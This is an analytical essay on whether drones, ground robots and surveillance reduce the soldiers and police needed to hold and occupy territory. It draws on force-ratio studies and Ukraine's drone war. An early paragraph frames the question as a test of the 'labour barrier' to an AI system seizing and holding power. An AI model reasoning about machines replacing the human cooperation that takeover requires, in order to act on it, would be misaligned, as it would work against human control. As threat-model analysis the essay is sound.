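# Whether drones, autonomy and automated surveillance cut the manpower needed to fight and occupy

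## How many people does it take to fight for a country and occupy it?

Taking and keeping territory has always depended mainly on soldiers and police officers. Machines now do part of their work. Small drones find and kill troops at the front, remotely steered robots carry supplies and wounded soldiers, and cameras and software monitor streets and borders. Governments buy these systems to spare lives, to make up for scarce recruits, or because the machines do some tasks better. It is hard to establish whether an army or police force with such machines needs fewer people overall, because any saving has to be measured against an estimate of how many people the work took before.

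The number of people needed also bears on whether an AI system could seize and hold power. One reason to doubt that it could is the labour barrier, the claim that taking over and running a society needs so many cooperating people that no small group or machine could do it alone. This argument weakens to the extent that machines can do those people's work.

### Four jobs

Conquering and keeping a country involves four jobs, and the number of people each one needs depends on something different.

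Destroying enemy forces depends mostly on how many troops the enemy has, how well it hides them and what weapons each side has. Aircraft, artillery and drones can do much of the destruction from a distance. They can also deny ground, which means making it deadly for the enemy to use, without anyone standing on it.

Holding ground means keeping forces there and keeping the enemy out. The number of troops needed depends on the length of the front, the terrain and the need to relieve tired troops. The central task of an occupation is controlling the population, which involves running patrols and checkpoints, making arrests, guarding buildings and protecting people who cooperate. That work grows with the number of inhabitants. Governing them also takes officials to collect taxes, run courts and maintain the water supply.

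An army can be very good at fighting and still have far too few people to occupy a country. Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told Congress that stabilising the country would take "several hundred thousand" American troops. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called that estimate "wildly off the mark". The invasion succeeded, but the disorder and insurgency that followed seemed to prove Shinseki right (Woodford, 2016, *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*).

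### Counting by inhabitants

The usual measure of manpower for the third job is the force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants of a controlled area. Its best-known source is the article *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) by James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Quinlivan argued that planners can infer very little from the number of guerrillas about how many troops they need to defeat them. Most of the force protects people where they live and cuts the insurgents off from them, so it has to grow with the population even if there are few insurgents.

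He illustrated the point with past operations, adding up soldiers and police in each.

| Case | Security force | Inhabitants | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policing, United States, 1993 | sworn officers only | whole country | 2.3 |
| US Constabulary, Germany, after 1945 (planned) | one constable per 450 Germans | most of the American Zone | 2.2 |
| UN mission, Cambodia, early 1990s | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
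| Indian forces, Punjab, early 1990s | about 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| US intervention, Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| British and local forces, Malaya, 1952 | over 111,000 | 5.5 million | about 20 |
| British and local forces, Northern Ireland | about 32,000 | 1.6 million | about 20 |

The highest ratio is almost ten times the lowest, and the low ratios do not all describe the same kind of success. The UN force in Cambodia had no presence outside the large towns and no plausible means of coercing the armed factions. According to Quinlivan, the same ratio was enough in Germany for limited police duties, such as keeping public order and controlling the black market. Germany had surrendered, and nine American divisions had occupied the zone before the Constabulary existed. The switch to a police force came from a shortage of soldiers. The Marshall Foundation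 (2026) describes how demobilisation led General George Marshall to suggest replacing the "army type" occupation with a "police type" one, with a smaller tactical reserve behind the new force. The planned ratio of 2.2 does not count that reserve.

The ratio for Malaya depends heavily on which forces are counted. Quinlivan's figure of about 20 includes regular troops, regular police and full-time special constables. Britain also had a Home Guard of 210,000 there in 1953, though some of its members were unarmed or inactive at any given time. Including all of them would raise the ratio to about 58.

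The US Army and Marine Corps nevertheless took one number from this material, 20 per 1,000, and put it in their December 2006 counterinsurgency manual as a minimum for effective operations. Officials and journalists also used it as a rule of thumb. Woodford credits Quinlivan with concluding that success required 20, but in the article Quinlivan sorts the cases into bands (one to four, four to ten, above ten), calls them "suggestive rather than definitive", and treats a large enough force as necessary for success but never sufficient. Joint doctrine omitted the number in 2009, and Woodford reports that it was also gone from the U.S. Army's *Insurgencies and Countering Insurgencies* (2014), which replaced the 2006 manual.

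### Does anything happen at 20?

Woodford reports that a 2011 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found no support for the idea that forces mostly fail below 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and mostly succeed above it. Friedman started from a dataset of 173 insurgencies since the First World War and added his own figures for troop strength, area, population and the size of the insurgent force. Neither the total number of troops nor the number per unit of area correlated with who won. Troops per inhabitant did correlate with success when he counted only the inhabitants of the area where the fighting took place, but the effect was weak. Going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 raised the probability of success by less than 15 percent.

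The main evidence on the other side is *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It fitted a logistic regression, a curve that gives a probability of success for each density, to 41 counterinsurgency campaigns with peak densities from 2 to 91 per 1,000. The probability is 50 percent at 16 per 1,000 and 75 percent at 40. If density is the only input, those two points fix the rest of the curve, which implies roughly 38 percent at 5 per 1,000 and 95 percent at 80. That is a rise of 57 percentage points over the range where Friedman found almost none.

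The studies' different definitions of success probably explain part of the gap. Kneece and colleagues counted a campaign as a success if the insurgents did not defeat the government side militarily, so a stalemate counted as a win. They say this choice, along with their scoring of certain wars as indecisive, helps explain why their findings differ from those of other researchers. Large numbers of troops may be much better at preventing defeat than at producing a settlement. Governments also tend to send more troops to wars that are going badly, which would make troops look less useful than they are, and none of these datasets can easily correct for this. Most of the studies also use a single peak troop figure for a war that may have lasted decades.

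Even on the more favourable curve, though, 20 per 1,000 is not a threshold. The chance of success there is about 55 percent, slightly better than at 16 and slightly worse than at 25. Kneece and colleagues defend 20 as a minimum, but they suggest 40 to 50 for high confidence and report losses in three campaigns with more than 50. John McGrath, a US Army historian, calculated a historical average of only 13.26. Twenty is best read as a round number from the middle of a wide range, which gives a sense of how large the task is but doesn't help predict who wins.

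A force below the old benchmark can still succeed, so a small occupying force with good sensors might be enough. But if Friedman is right that extra soldiers add little, a machine that does the same work as an extra soldier also adds little.

### The arithmetic, and where it stops making sense

At 20 per 1,000, a city of one million people needs 20,000 soldiers and police. A country of 40 million needs 800,000.

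The requirement is larger if those people come from abroad and go home between tours. If a fraction *f* of the available force is deployed at any time and each tour lasts *T* months, soldiers spend *T*(1 − *f*)/*f* months at home between tours. With six-month tours, they get 12 months at home if a third of the force is deployed and 24 if a fifth is, which matches Quinlivan's figures. Keeping 20,000 people in the city therefore takes a total force of 60,000 with 12 months at home, or 100,000 with 24. Quinlivan calculated that even half the ratio, 10 per 1,000 in a single city of a million, could tie up about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions as they stood in 1995. He concluded that many countries are too big for outsiders to stabilise.

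At 20 per 1,000, occupying a world of 8.2 billion people would take 164 million. This figure shows the scale and is not an estimate. It extrapolates from small, contested places to the whole world, and no one has ever occupied anything close to that. It also assumes that people everywhere need the level of control that Britain applied in Malaya. The Constabulary's 2.2 per 1,000 would give 18 million, and 40 per 1,000 would give 328 million. Not all of these people would have to come from outside, because the ratios count local police and troops. A conqueror who kept existing forces obedient would start with much of the labour already in place. Kneece and colleagues' count for the peak of the American "surge" in Iraq, for example, reaches 20 per 1,000 only because it includes Iraqi forces as well as the Americans and their allies.

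### Most soldiers do not fight

A force ratio counts everyone in uniform, but a large part of any army does not fight or patrol. *The Other End of the Spear* (McGrath, 2007) shows the combat share of American forces abroad falling from 53 percent in France in 1918 to 39 percent in Europe in 1945, 35 percent in Vietnam in 1968 and 30 percent in the Gulf in 1991. The rest ran headquarters, moved fuel and ammunition, repaired vehicles, treated the wounded and maintained the bases. Even these shares may be too high, since commanders often borrow soldiers from combat units for other chores and the organisation charts do not show it.

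The share of soldiers who did the fighting fell most between the two world wars, which McGrath attributes to mass motorisation. Trucks and tanks gave each soldier far more reach and firepower, while logistics grew from 39 to 45 percent of the force and headquarters doubled from 8 to 16 percent. Headquarters' share kept rising despite better communications, reaching 38 percent among American troops in Germany in 1974 before it fell again.

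Police forces have a smaller share of support staff than armies do. Quinlivan's figures for the United States are 2.3 sworn officers per 1,000 inhabitants and 3.1 police employees once civilian staff are included, so about three quarters of police employees are officers. An occupation that relies on local police therefore puts more people on the street for the same headcount than one that relies on an expeditionary army.

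The number of people a machine saves depends on how it changes the work of those who support the fighters. In an army where one soldier in three fights, replacing a rifleman with a machine might also remove some of the work of the two people who feed, move and direct him. But the machine might need its own mechanics, operators and supply line, which would reduce or eliminate the saving.

### Substitution and displacement

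A machine *substitutes* for labour when the same result takes fewer people in total. It *displaces* labour when the people move to other tasks.

An army might install cameras and remotely operated guns at a fuel depot and cut the number of guards from 40 to 12. If ten people watch the screens and repair the equipment, and the depot is as safe as before, 22 people now do the work of 40. The machines have substituted for 18 people and displaced the work of ten others to screens and repairs. If the screens, repairs, software and spare parts instead take 28 people, some of them in another city and on a contractor's payroll, the total is still 40. The depot's commander would report a 70 percent cut in guards in both cases. If thieves start getting in more often, even the first case isn't pure substitution, because the depot is less safe.

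The American army in Iraq is a real example of the same accounting problem. In January 2005 it had 135,000 soldiers there, and McGrath classes 40 percent of them as combat troops, a higher share than in Vietnam or the Gulf. That count excludes civilian contractors doing support work that soldiers used to do, as well as support troops across the border in Kuwait. Including both groups raises the total to 223,000 people and lowers the combat share to 25 percent, the lowest in any of his cases. The contractors also needed protection, so two combat brigades were almost permanently occupied with guarding large bases and the support work inside them.

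## Can drones hold ground, or only deny it to the enemy?

The front in Ukraine is more than a thousand kilometres long, and Ukraine doesn't have enough soldiers to hold it. Since 2023 its army has relied more and more on drones to stop Russian attacks, which makes the war the best test so far of whether machines can do the work of infantry in a defensive line.

Analysts use the term "kill zone" for the strip on both sides of the front where drones can find and strike almost anything that moves. Drones deny this ground to both armies, but holding it is harder because someone also has to deal with the attackers who get through.

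### How a kill zone works

Crews keep reconnaissance drones over the enemy's roads, tree lines and villages around the clock. When a crew spots a target, it passes the location to whoever can hit it. Ukrainian units do this through Delta, software that combines drone video, sensors and weapons in one live picture of the battlefield. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, reports that the defence ministry made Delta mandatory for all units in August 2025. The typical weapon is an FPV drone, a small, cheap drone that a pilot steers into the target using video from its camera. If one misses, the pilot can send another.

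Drones also lay mines. The war correspondent David Axe describes an attack near Razine, in eastern Ukraine, in which Russian commanders apparently hoped winter fog would hide their vehicles. But thermal cameras on Ukrainian drones could see through the fog, and a nearby river kept the vehicles to predictable routes. They hit drone-laid mines at a bend in the road, and then Ukrainian FPV drones, artillery and rocket launchers attacked them.

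The same methods cut off supplies. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, visited Ukraine in October 2025. He reports in *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that vehicles can barely move within 15 kilometres of the front. Infantry have to walk the last 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. Larger drones reach much further. In May 2026 Ukrainian crews struck tanker trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front, and Russian sources reported attacks on a highway more than 160 kilometres behind it.

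A kill zone also depends on its drone pilots, many of whom are within the enemy's reach. When they die, the ground they were covering may have no other protection. Ryan found that Russian commanders had made Ukrainian drone control centres their main tactical target. Ukraine's drone forces, in turn, reported attacks on 117 Russian launch positions in one 24-hour period in May 2026.

Drones and artillery work very well together against vehicles. In December 2025 they stopped a Russian attack near Dobropillia by 24 armoured vehicles and dozens of motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles, and destroyed 21 armoured vehicles, as Euromaidan Press' *ISW: Russian forces will remain locked in slow foot-paced advances* reports.

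The zone was roughly 3 to 5 kilometres deep in 2023 and 2024. By late May 2026 the Institute for the Study of War estimated that it extended 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line, and judged that neither army could mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres. A strip 15 to 25 kilometres deep on each side of a thousand-kilometre front covers 30,000 to 50,000 square kilometres, an area between the sizes of Belgium and Slovakia.

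### Twelve soldiers on ten kilometres

Very few Ukrainian soldiers now stand in the forward positions. In *'We don't have infantry'* (2026), Livingstone reports that frontline units often have 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and some only 30 percent. In some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, or one soldier for every 400 to 800 metres. At that density, 1,200 to 2,400 people could man the entire line. The real number is higher because the figure describes only the thinnest sectors, but it shows how small a part of a large army now holds the front in the sense most people picture.

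Troops are spread thinly for two reasons, which have different implications for manpower. The first is a shortage of soldiers. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in January 2026 that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000. The second is that soldiers who gather in the kill zone attract strikes, so even an army with plenty of recruits would spread them out. The soldiers who remain spend most of their time hiding. The New York Times' *No winter lull in the age of drone warfare* (2026) quotes Salo as saying that staying in a bunker and avoiding movement greatly improves the chances of survival.

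Ukraine's line is thin partly because drones do some of the soldiers' work and partly because Ukraine can't find enough soldiers. A thin line therefore doesn't by itself prove that drones have made the absent soldiers unnecessary. Where the cause is a shortage of soldiers, the army may be holding its ground less well.

The French analyst Clément Molin argues that fields and villages have become easier to defend than large cities (quoted in Euromaidan Press, 2026). Drone crews quickly spot infantry in the open, and ditches and barbed wire slow them down, so the defender needs fewer soldiers. In a city, attackers can move from building to building under cover.

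### Walking through the gaps

Russia has exploited the thin line by sending small teams through it on foot. Vehicles and large formations are destroyed in the kill zone, but two or three men on foot are much harder to find, especially if they move through woods, ruins or pipes. Ryan describes teams of two to four soldiers, and sometimes single men under thermal blankets, which hide body heat from a drone's camera. Ukrainian positions can be up to 1,000 metres apart, usually with no second line behind them, and the teams look for these gaps and walk through.

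In the slow stage that follows, the men who survive meet at an agreed point behind the Ukrainian positions and wait for others. When enough have gathered, usually about a squad, they attack a strongpoint. Other groups look for headquarters and drone crews. Where the Russians can't find a gap, they may try to make one with glide bombs, which aircraft release from well behind the front. Ukrainian commanders call the approach "1,000 bites".

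An infiltrating team's one serious weakness used to be that it could walk beyond the range of the drones guiding it. Axe reports that a Ukrainian drone operator north of Lyman recently saw a Russian assault group bring its own drone operators along, for the first time in four years of war.

Many soldiers die in infiltration attacks. Fedorov put Russian losses in the Donetsk region at 156 soldiers for every square kilometre gained, and he set a target of more than 200, at which he thinks further advances become impossible. Drones increase the losses an army takes when it crosses the ground, but an army willing to accept those losses can still cross it.

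As a result, Ukrainian and Russian strongpoints are now mixed together across the kill zone, and the Institute for the Study of War writes that neither side holds a continuous front. Over much of this area neither army keeps the other out, so neither really holds it.

### Robots in place of soldiers

Ukraine says a machine has held a position with no soldiers present, which would be the strongest evidence that machines can hold ground. Its Third Army Corps reported that a single remotely controlled ground robot with a machine gun held a frontline position for 45 days in late 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, by the researcher David Kirichenko. Mykola Zinkevych of the corps said that only the robot was at the position.

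The robot needed maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times over the mission. Either people went out to it or it drove back to them and left the position empty for a while. Someone also had to watch through its camera. The arrangement still served its purpose of taking soldiers out of a very dangerous place. But the only source for the claim is the unit that ran the mission, and Kirichenko doesn't report how hard the Russians tried to take the position, so it's unclear whether the robot could survive a determined attack.

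Taking ground is harder. Ukraine announced in April 2026 that robots alone had captured a position, but a much larger attempt failed that autumn. Russian Telegram channels cited in Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributed the failed attack to the Third Army Corps and counted 28 robots. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. The Slovenian article *Nove razsežnosti vojne* names one of the channels, the pro-war Voyenny Osvedomitel, and describes the clash as possibly the largest ever filmed between ground robots.

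Ukraine attacked Russian lines with remotely steered robots and no infantry, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). Russian sources said their troops had repelled the attack. They had an interest in saying so, but Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concluded that the Russian drones had won. He expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed.

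An army can repeat a failed attack that loses 28 machines and no people. But the attack also showed that a kill zone works against robots much as it does against trucks. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports that figure alongside the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of only 3,213 since 2022. Both counts put losses in the thousands, but the discrepancy, probably due to different definitions, is a reason to treat official robot statistics with care.

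Ryan heard from people in Ukraine that armed ground robots had done less well in combat units than their developers hoped, except in supply runs and evacuating the wounded. One difficulty, Kirichenko explains, is that when a few Russian soldiers slip into a town, someone has to go in, clear the buildings and stay there, which Ukraine's robots can't yet do.

### Replacement or extension?

Livingstone argues in her report that Ukraine now in many cases replaces infantry with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery directed by unmanned systems, rather than just supplementing infantry with technology. She describes the soldiers who remain at the front as a "skeleton crew" that controls the machines.

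Ryan disagrees, writing that drones extend what soldiers can do but "cannot replace a soldier holding ground". Part of his evidence is that Ukraine's brigades have all kept three to five infantry battalions, even though nearly every brigade also has one or two drone battalions. He also warns that much of the data on drones comes from drone units, which compete for money and equipment and so have good reason to advertise their results.

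The second point is strong and applies directly to the 45-day robot. The first is weaker, because a brigade may keep five infantry battalions on its organisation chart with half their posts unfilled. The army's commanders would like more infantry, and the chart reflects that preference rather than the number of infantrymen the brigade needs now that it has drones.

The two positions are also closer than they sound, because an army can replace most of the soldiers in a sector and still need the last dozen. Livingstone's figures include those dozen. The view of Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, fits both positions. According to Kirichenko, he says that robots already allow the army to take people off the front line, but that the technology can't yet replace humans at scale.

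They disagree about whether a front with many drones and few soldiers holds as well as one with more soldiers would. If it does, drones have substituted for infantry, but if attackers get through more easily, Ukraine has accepted a worse defence because it had no choice. The record of territory gained and lost gives some indication of which is true.

### What the map shows

Russia captured 4,831 square kilometres of Ukraine in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025). That is about 0.8 percent of the country.

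| Period | Russian advance, square kilometres per day |
|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | 9.76 |
| All of 2025 | 13.2 |
| January to April 2026, without infiltrated areas | 2.9 |
| 1 January to 21 May 2026, with infiltrated areas | 4.6 |

The first two rows imply that Russia advanced by almost 15 square kilometres a day over the last eight months of 2025. The institute attributes the faster pace that year to new technology and a change in assault tactics. Infiltration had become the main form of attack, and Russian drone units had learned to cut the roads that supplied Ukrainian positions. This supports Ryan, because Ukraine had an enormous number of drones in 2025 and small groups on foot still got past them and took ground.

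However, they took it very slowly. Capturing the city of Pokrovsk alone took 22 months. With so few defenders per kilometre, an army without drones would almost certainly have lost far more ground. Drones clearly did work, though imperfectly, that would otherwise have needed many more soldiers.

Events in early 2026 are harder to reconcile with Ryan's view. Ukrainian infantry was still very thin in February, when Livingstone wrote, yet Russia advanced 70 percent more slowly in the first four months of the year than it had a year earlier. In April Russia lost a net 116 square kilometres. An increase in Ukrainian infantry can't explain much of this, so other things must have changed.

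The balance of drones was one factor. When Ryan visited in October 2025, frontline commands told him that Russia had a slight lead in drone innovation. A Ukrainian presidential official said that by April 2026 Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. Ukrainian crews were killing more Russian drone pilots and striking more supply routes, which left infiltrating soldiers without cover or food. The same few infantrymen seem able to hold a sector much better when their side is winning the drone fight. The number of soldiers that drones can replace therefore depends on which side is ahead, and an army that relies on drones has to keep its lead.

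Drones were one of several changes. SpaceX cut off Russian troops' access to its Starlink satellite internet on 1 February 2026, which disrupted their communications. Russian losses had reportedly exceeded recruitment every month since December, so there were fewer men to send through the gaps. The institute also credits better Ukrainian planning. The available data don't show how much each change contributed.

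The daily averages also depend on what analysts count as control. Including areas that Russian soldiers had infiltrated raises the 2026 figure by more than half, although the two figures cover slightly different periods. Where the armies' positions are mixed together, analysts have to decide who controls a field that neither side can safely cross, so a small change in the map may reflect a change in that judgement.

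### Taking ground back

Ukraine's advances are better evidence of what drones can't do alone. UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground* reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy as saying that Ukrainian offensives in 2026 had retaken more than 800 square kilometres. The figure comes from the government and equals about a sixth of the area Russia took in 2025.

In Operation Vivaldi, the autumn offensive near Lyman, drones did most of the preparation, but soldiers had to walk in and take the positions. Preparations began in May, and for months Ukrainian forces choked off supplies to the drone operators and electronic warfare crews who supported the Russian defence. Small assault groups then moved in, mostly by infiltration, and advanced 10 to 15 kilometres. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, judges in *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide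 of the war* (2026) that the methods were much the same as in earlier operations and that there was "not even a hint of maneuver warfare". For *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (2026), Terajima interviewed a 37-year-old soldier who crossed a mined field and a river under artillery fire before FPV drones came after him and he became convinced that they would kill him.

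Armour has also started to return. In March 2026 Ukrainian vehicles got 19 kilometres behind the last observed Russian positions near Oleksandrivka. The Institute for the Study of War believes such attacks were impossible a year earlier, and attributes them to Ukrainian crews briefly controlling the air over a small area. One Russian military blogger claimed that the crews had flown 300 to 400 drones at once over a sector 20 kilometres deep. *Ukraine sent a spiked tank and a Bradley into Russian drone fire* (Axe, 2026) describes a similar action in October, in which metal spikes protected a tank from Russian drones and Ukrainian drones escorted the vehicles home.

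Two commanders of Ukrainian assault regiments, including Dmytro Filatov of the First Separate Assault Regiment, now want to make this tactic, which they call "Phalanx", a standard method. The New York Times reported on their work on 3 December 2026, and the Irish Times carried the report the next day as *Can Ukraine beak the deadlock at the front?* (2026). It describes two tanks that kept moving towards a frontline village while Russian drones hit their hulls. A Lithuanian reprint appeared as Meheut and Konovalova's *Pribloškė net karo ekspertus*.

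The tactic has three stages, according to the report as quoted in *NYT* (Mulko, 2026), a summary for Russian state television's website. The attackers first cut the supply lines to isolate the Russian troops. They then destroy the enemy's drone crews to prevent them from striking back. Finally, an armoured column breaks through with drones overhead, and the tanks draw fire and give cover while the infantry advances. The Ukrainian news agency UNN's *ЗСУ повертають танки на поле бою завдяки новій тактиці* (2026) credits the tactic with freeing more than 200 square kilometres and 14 settlements. Germany has provided $430 million for drones, vehicles and equipment for the units that use it.

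The main problem is a lack of people, which money won't solve. The tactic needs drone pilots, tank crews and infantry who have trained together, artillery to support them, and soldiers to stay in the villages afterwards. Life.ru's *Танки уязвимы, людей не хватает* (2026), a summary from a Russian state-funded site, lists the shortage of personnel among the main obstacles to wider use. The site has an incentive to stress Ukrainian weaknesses, but Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, had also called the lack of people the army's main problem in March. Two assault regiments may be able to gather enough trained soldiers for an attack, but a brigade at half strength would have to pull them out of a line that already has one soldier every few hundred metres.

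## Has the drone war reduced the number of people needed, or moved them to other jobs?

Ukraine has few infantry at the front, but its armed forces still number about 800,000, and a growing share of them work with drones. Whether drones save labour depends on how many people it takes to operate each one and how many the army would need without it.

### Who works on one FPV flight

The fullest breakdown of an FPV crew comes from RSI Europe, a company that trains such crews and draws on experience from Ukraine.

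| Job | Work | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | flies the drone through video goggles | 1 |
| Navigator | leads the crew, watches a second video feed from a reconnaissance drone and talks the pilot onto the target | 1 |
| Explosives engineer | fits the charge and checks the drone, often outside cover | 1 |
| Relay pilot | keeps another drone in the air to pass on the radio signal | 1, if the crew uses an airborne relay |
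| Driver | moves the crew | 1, if the crew is mobile |
| Reconnaissance team | finds the target | 2 to 3 |
| Fire support officer | coordinates strikes from the command post | shared by many crews |
| Repair technician | fixes and modifies drones | shared by many crews |

The strike itself therefore takes three to five people, or five to eight with the reconnaissance team. Smaller crews can do it, but they work more slowly and make more mistakes. Liudvikas Jaškūnas, an analyst at the company, says that flying six FPV drones at once takes six full crews and extra people to coordinate them. (Some heavy bombers already need less, since one Ukrainian unit lets a single pilot handle up to five, as Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports.)

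A training company has a reason to stress how many trained people a drone needs, but Ukraine's military advertises many of the same jobs. In a notice titled *FPV crew navigator*, the Unmanned Systems Forces seek someone to prepare missions, identify targets and log the results. Another of their notices lists openings for technicians and a drone lab engineer. The International Defense Legion of Ukraine's *How FPV drones are prepared for combat missions* describes engineers who test, rework and reprogram the drones before a crew gets them.

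About 80,000 people across the whole military work in Ukraine's drone programme, and 25,000 to 40,000 of them are active pilots, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?*. That leaves one to two other people for every pilot.

### A third of the losses from one soldier in forty

The Unmanned Systems Forces are a separate branch of Ukraine's military. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, said in June 2026 that they made up 2.5 percent of the armed forces and had caused about a third of Russian losses over the previous year, as RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026) reports.

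The drone branch, with 2.5 percent of the armed forces' personnel, caused a third of the losses, and the other 97.5 percent caused the rest. On average, a member of the drone branch therefore caused about 19.5 times as many losses as anyone else in the armed forces. If that ratio measured labour saved, 20,000 drone troops could replace 390,000 other soldiers.

Recent figures give a similar share. Brovdi's units counted 16,796 Russian soldiers hit in October and 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) calculates total losses of 54,400 and 68,104 for those months from the defence ministry's bulletins, which puts the branch's share at 31 and 29 percent. But all these numbers come from Ukraine's military. The branch counts its own hits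 and checks them in the Delta system, but successful units earn points they can exchange for more drones.

The comparison also measures drone crews against cooks, clerks and air defence troops, whose job isn't to kill Russian infantry. *Ukrainian Armed Forces pin hopes on foreign recruits* (Wilk, 2026), an analysis from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, estimates that 200,000 troops are directly engaged in combat. If 20,000 of those belong to the drone branch, the other 180,000 caused two thirds of the losses, and the drone branch's advantage per head falls from 19.5 to 4.5. The lower figure somewhat understates the advantage, because it counts the drone branch's support staff but not everyone else's. A fair figure is probably between 4.5 and 19.5.

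The claim also does not compare drones with infantry, because most other brigades have drones too. Drones account for up to 80 percent of the hits on enemy soldiers by Ukraine's Ground Forces, according to Ukrinform's *У Сухопутних військах ЗСУ створили Дронові сили* (2026). Brovdi says that the average strike crew in the defence forces makes about three confirmed hits a month, while crews of the same type in his branch make 15.2 (NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews*). Since both groups have drones, the fivefold gap must come from something else, such as better training, equipment or organisation.

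This objection weakens the case for Brovdi's branch more than the case for drones. If the 80,000 people in the drone programme are a tenth of the armed forces and cause 80 percent of the hits, each of them causes, on average, 36 times as many hits as someone elsewhere in the forces. These figures are rough, but drone crews clearly kill far more per person than the rest of the army.

The more serious problem is that Brovdi's count credits the whole result to the crew that flew the drone. Killing is only part of defending a country, and drone crews depend on other soldiers even for that. They can hit only what they can find, and Russian soldiers are easiest to find when they attack. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, reports that losses reached a record in October partly because Russian commanders ordered attacks with fixed deadlines. The 1st Azov Corps,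 which defends the sector near Dobropillia, told him that a junior commander with a deadline can't call off a failing attack. Ukrainian infantry also make Russian soldiers easier to find, because a team that runs into a defended trench has to stop or fight in view of the drones' cameras, when it could otherwise have walked on to the next wood.

Additional drone troops may also achieve less than the average suggests. In November 2025 the branch made up 2 percent of the armed forces and claimed 35 percent of the destruction and damage, according to the President of Ukraine's *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production* (2025). By June its share of personnel had grown by a quarter, but its share of the results had not risen. This is only weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the earlier figure includes targets other than soldiers and other brigades were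 expanding their own drone units. Brovdi wants to double the branch to 5 percent, which would be a better test.

### Porters and stretcher-bearers

Ground robots replace human work more directly. Ukraine's robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and the vast majority were simple supply runs (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 19 of every 20 robot tasks are supply or evacuation (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). The brigade's robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes in the same month a year later. The brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations.

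RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026) reports that a robot unit in the 32nd Mechanized Brigade completed more than 500 missions in roughly eight months and delivered 130 tonnes. The unit's leader, an officer with the callsign Witcher, equates that to 2,500 supply runs by infantry. On these figures, each mission carried an average of about 260 kilograms and replaced about five infantry runs of 52 kilograms each.

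That is about 310 runs a month. If a porter needs two days to walk to a position and back, he can make 15 runs a month, so the work takes about 21 porters. The real number might be twice that, because 52 kilograms is a heavy load to carry for 10 to 15 kilometres.

Witcher says that piloting five robots takes ten people, because a route lasts 4 to 18 hours and the pilots have to relieve each other. He doesn't count those who rebuild the robots' chassis, install satellite terminals and write software, and he won't disclose how many robots he has. The unit started with six people and is growing into a company. If it had about 20 members on average, it replaced 21 to 42 porters, so it saved between almost none and about half of the manpower.

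National figures don't show a growing saving per unit either. According to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, monthly missions rose from 7,500 in January to 14,000 in May, while the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 over six months. That is about 64 monthly missions per unit at the start and 61 at the end, close to Witcher's average. Ukraine got more missions by setting up more robot units, which need more operators. Unit counts for October would show whether this has changed.

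The robots also create dangerous new work. The crew in Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* drives a machine that moves at walking pace and bogs down in mud. When it stops, soldiers walk several kilometres with drones overhead to get it back. Russian crews land armed drones next to stranded robots to ambush the rescuers. Witcher and two comrades once went out to revive two robots stuck on the way to a wounded soldier. They missed their ride back, sat through rocket fire and walked 15 kilometres to safety, bringing the casualty with them.

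### Fewer losses, the same number of posts

The main benefit of robots is that fewer people die, which a unit's headcount doesn't show. An army needs people to fill its posts and to replace those it loses. If porters had made Witcher's 2,500 supply runs, and one run in a hundred had ended in a death or serious wound, his unit would have lost 25 porters, more than the 21 needed to do the work. It actually lost 38 robots and none of its people. He counts each lost robot as a life saved, but this is a guess, because a soldier on foot can hide in places where a robot can't.

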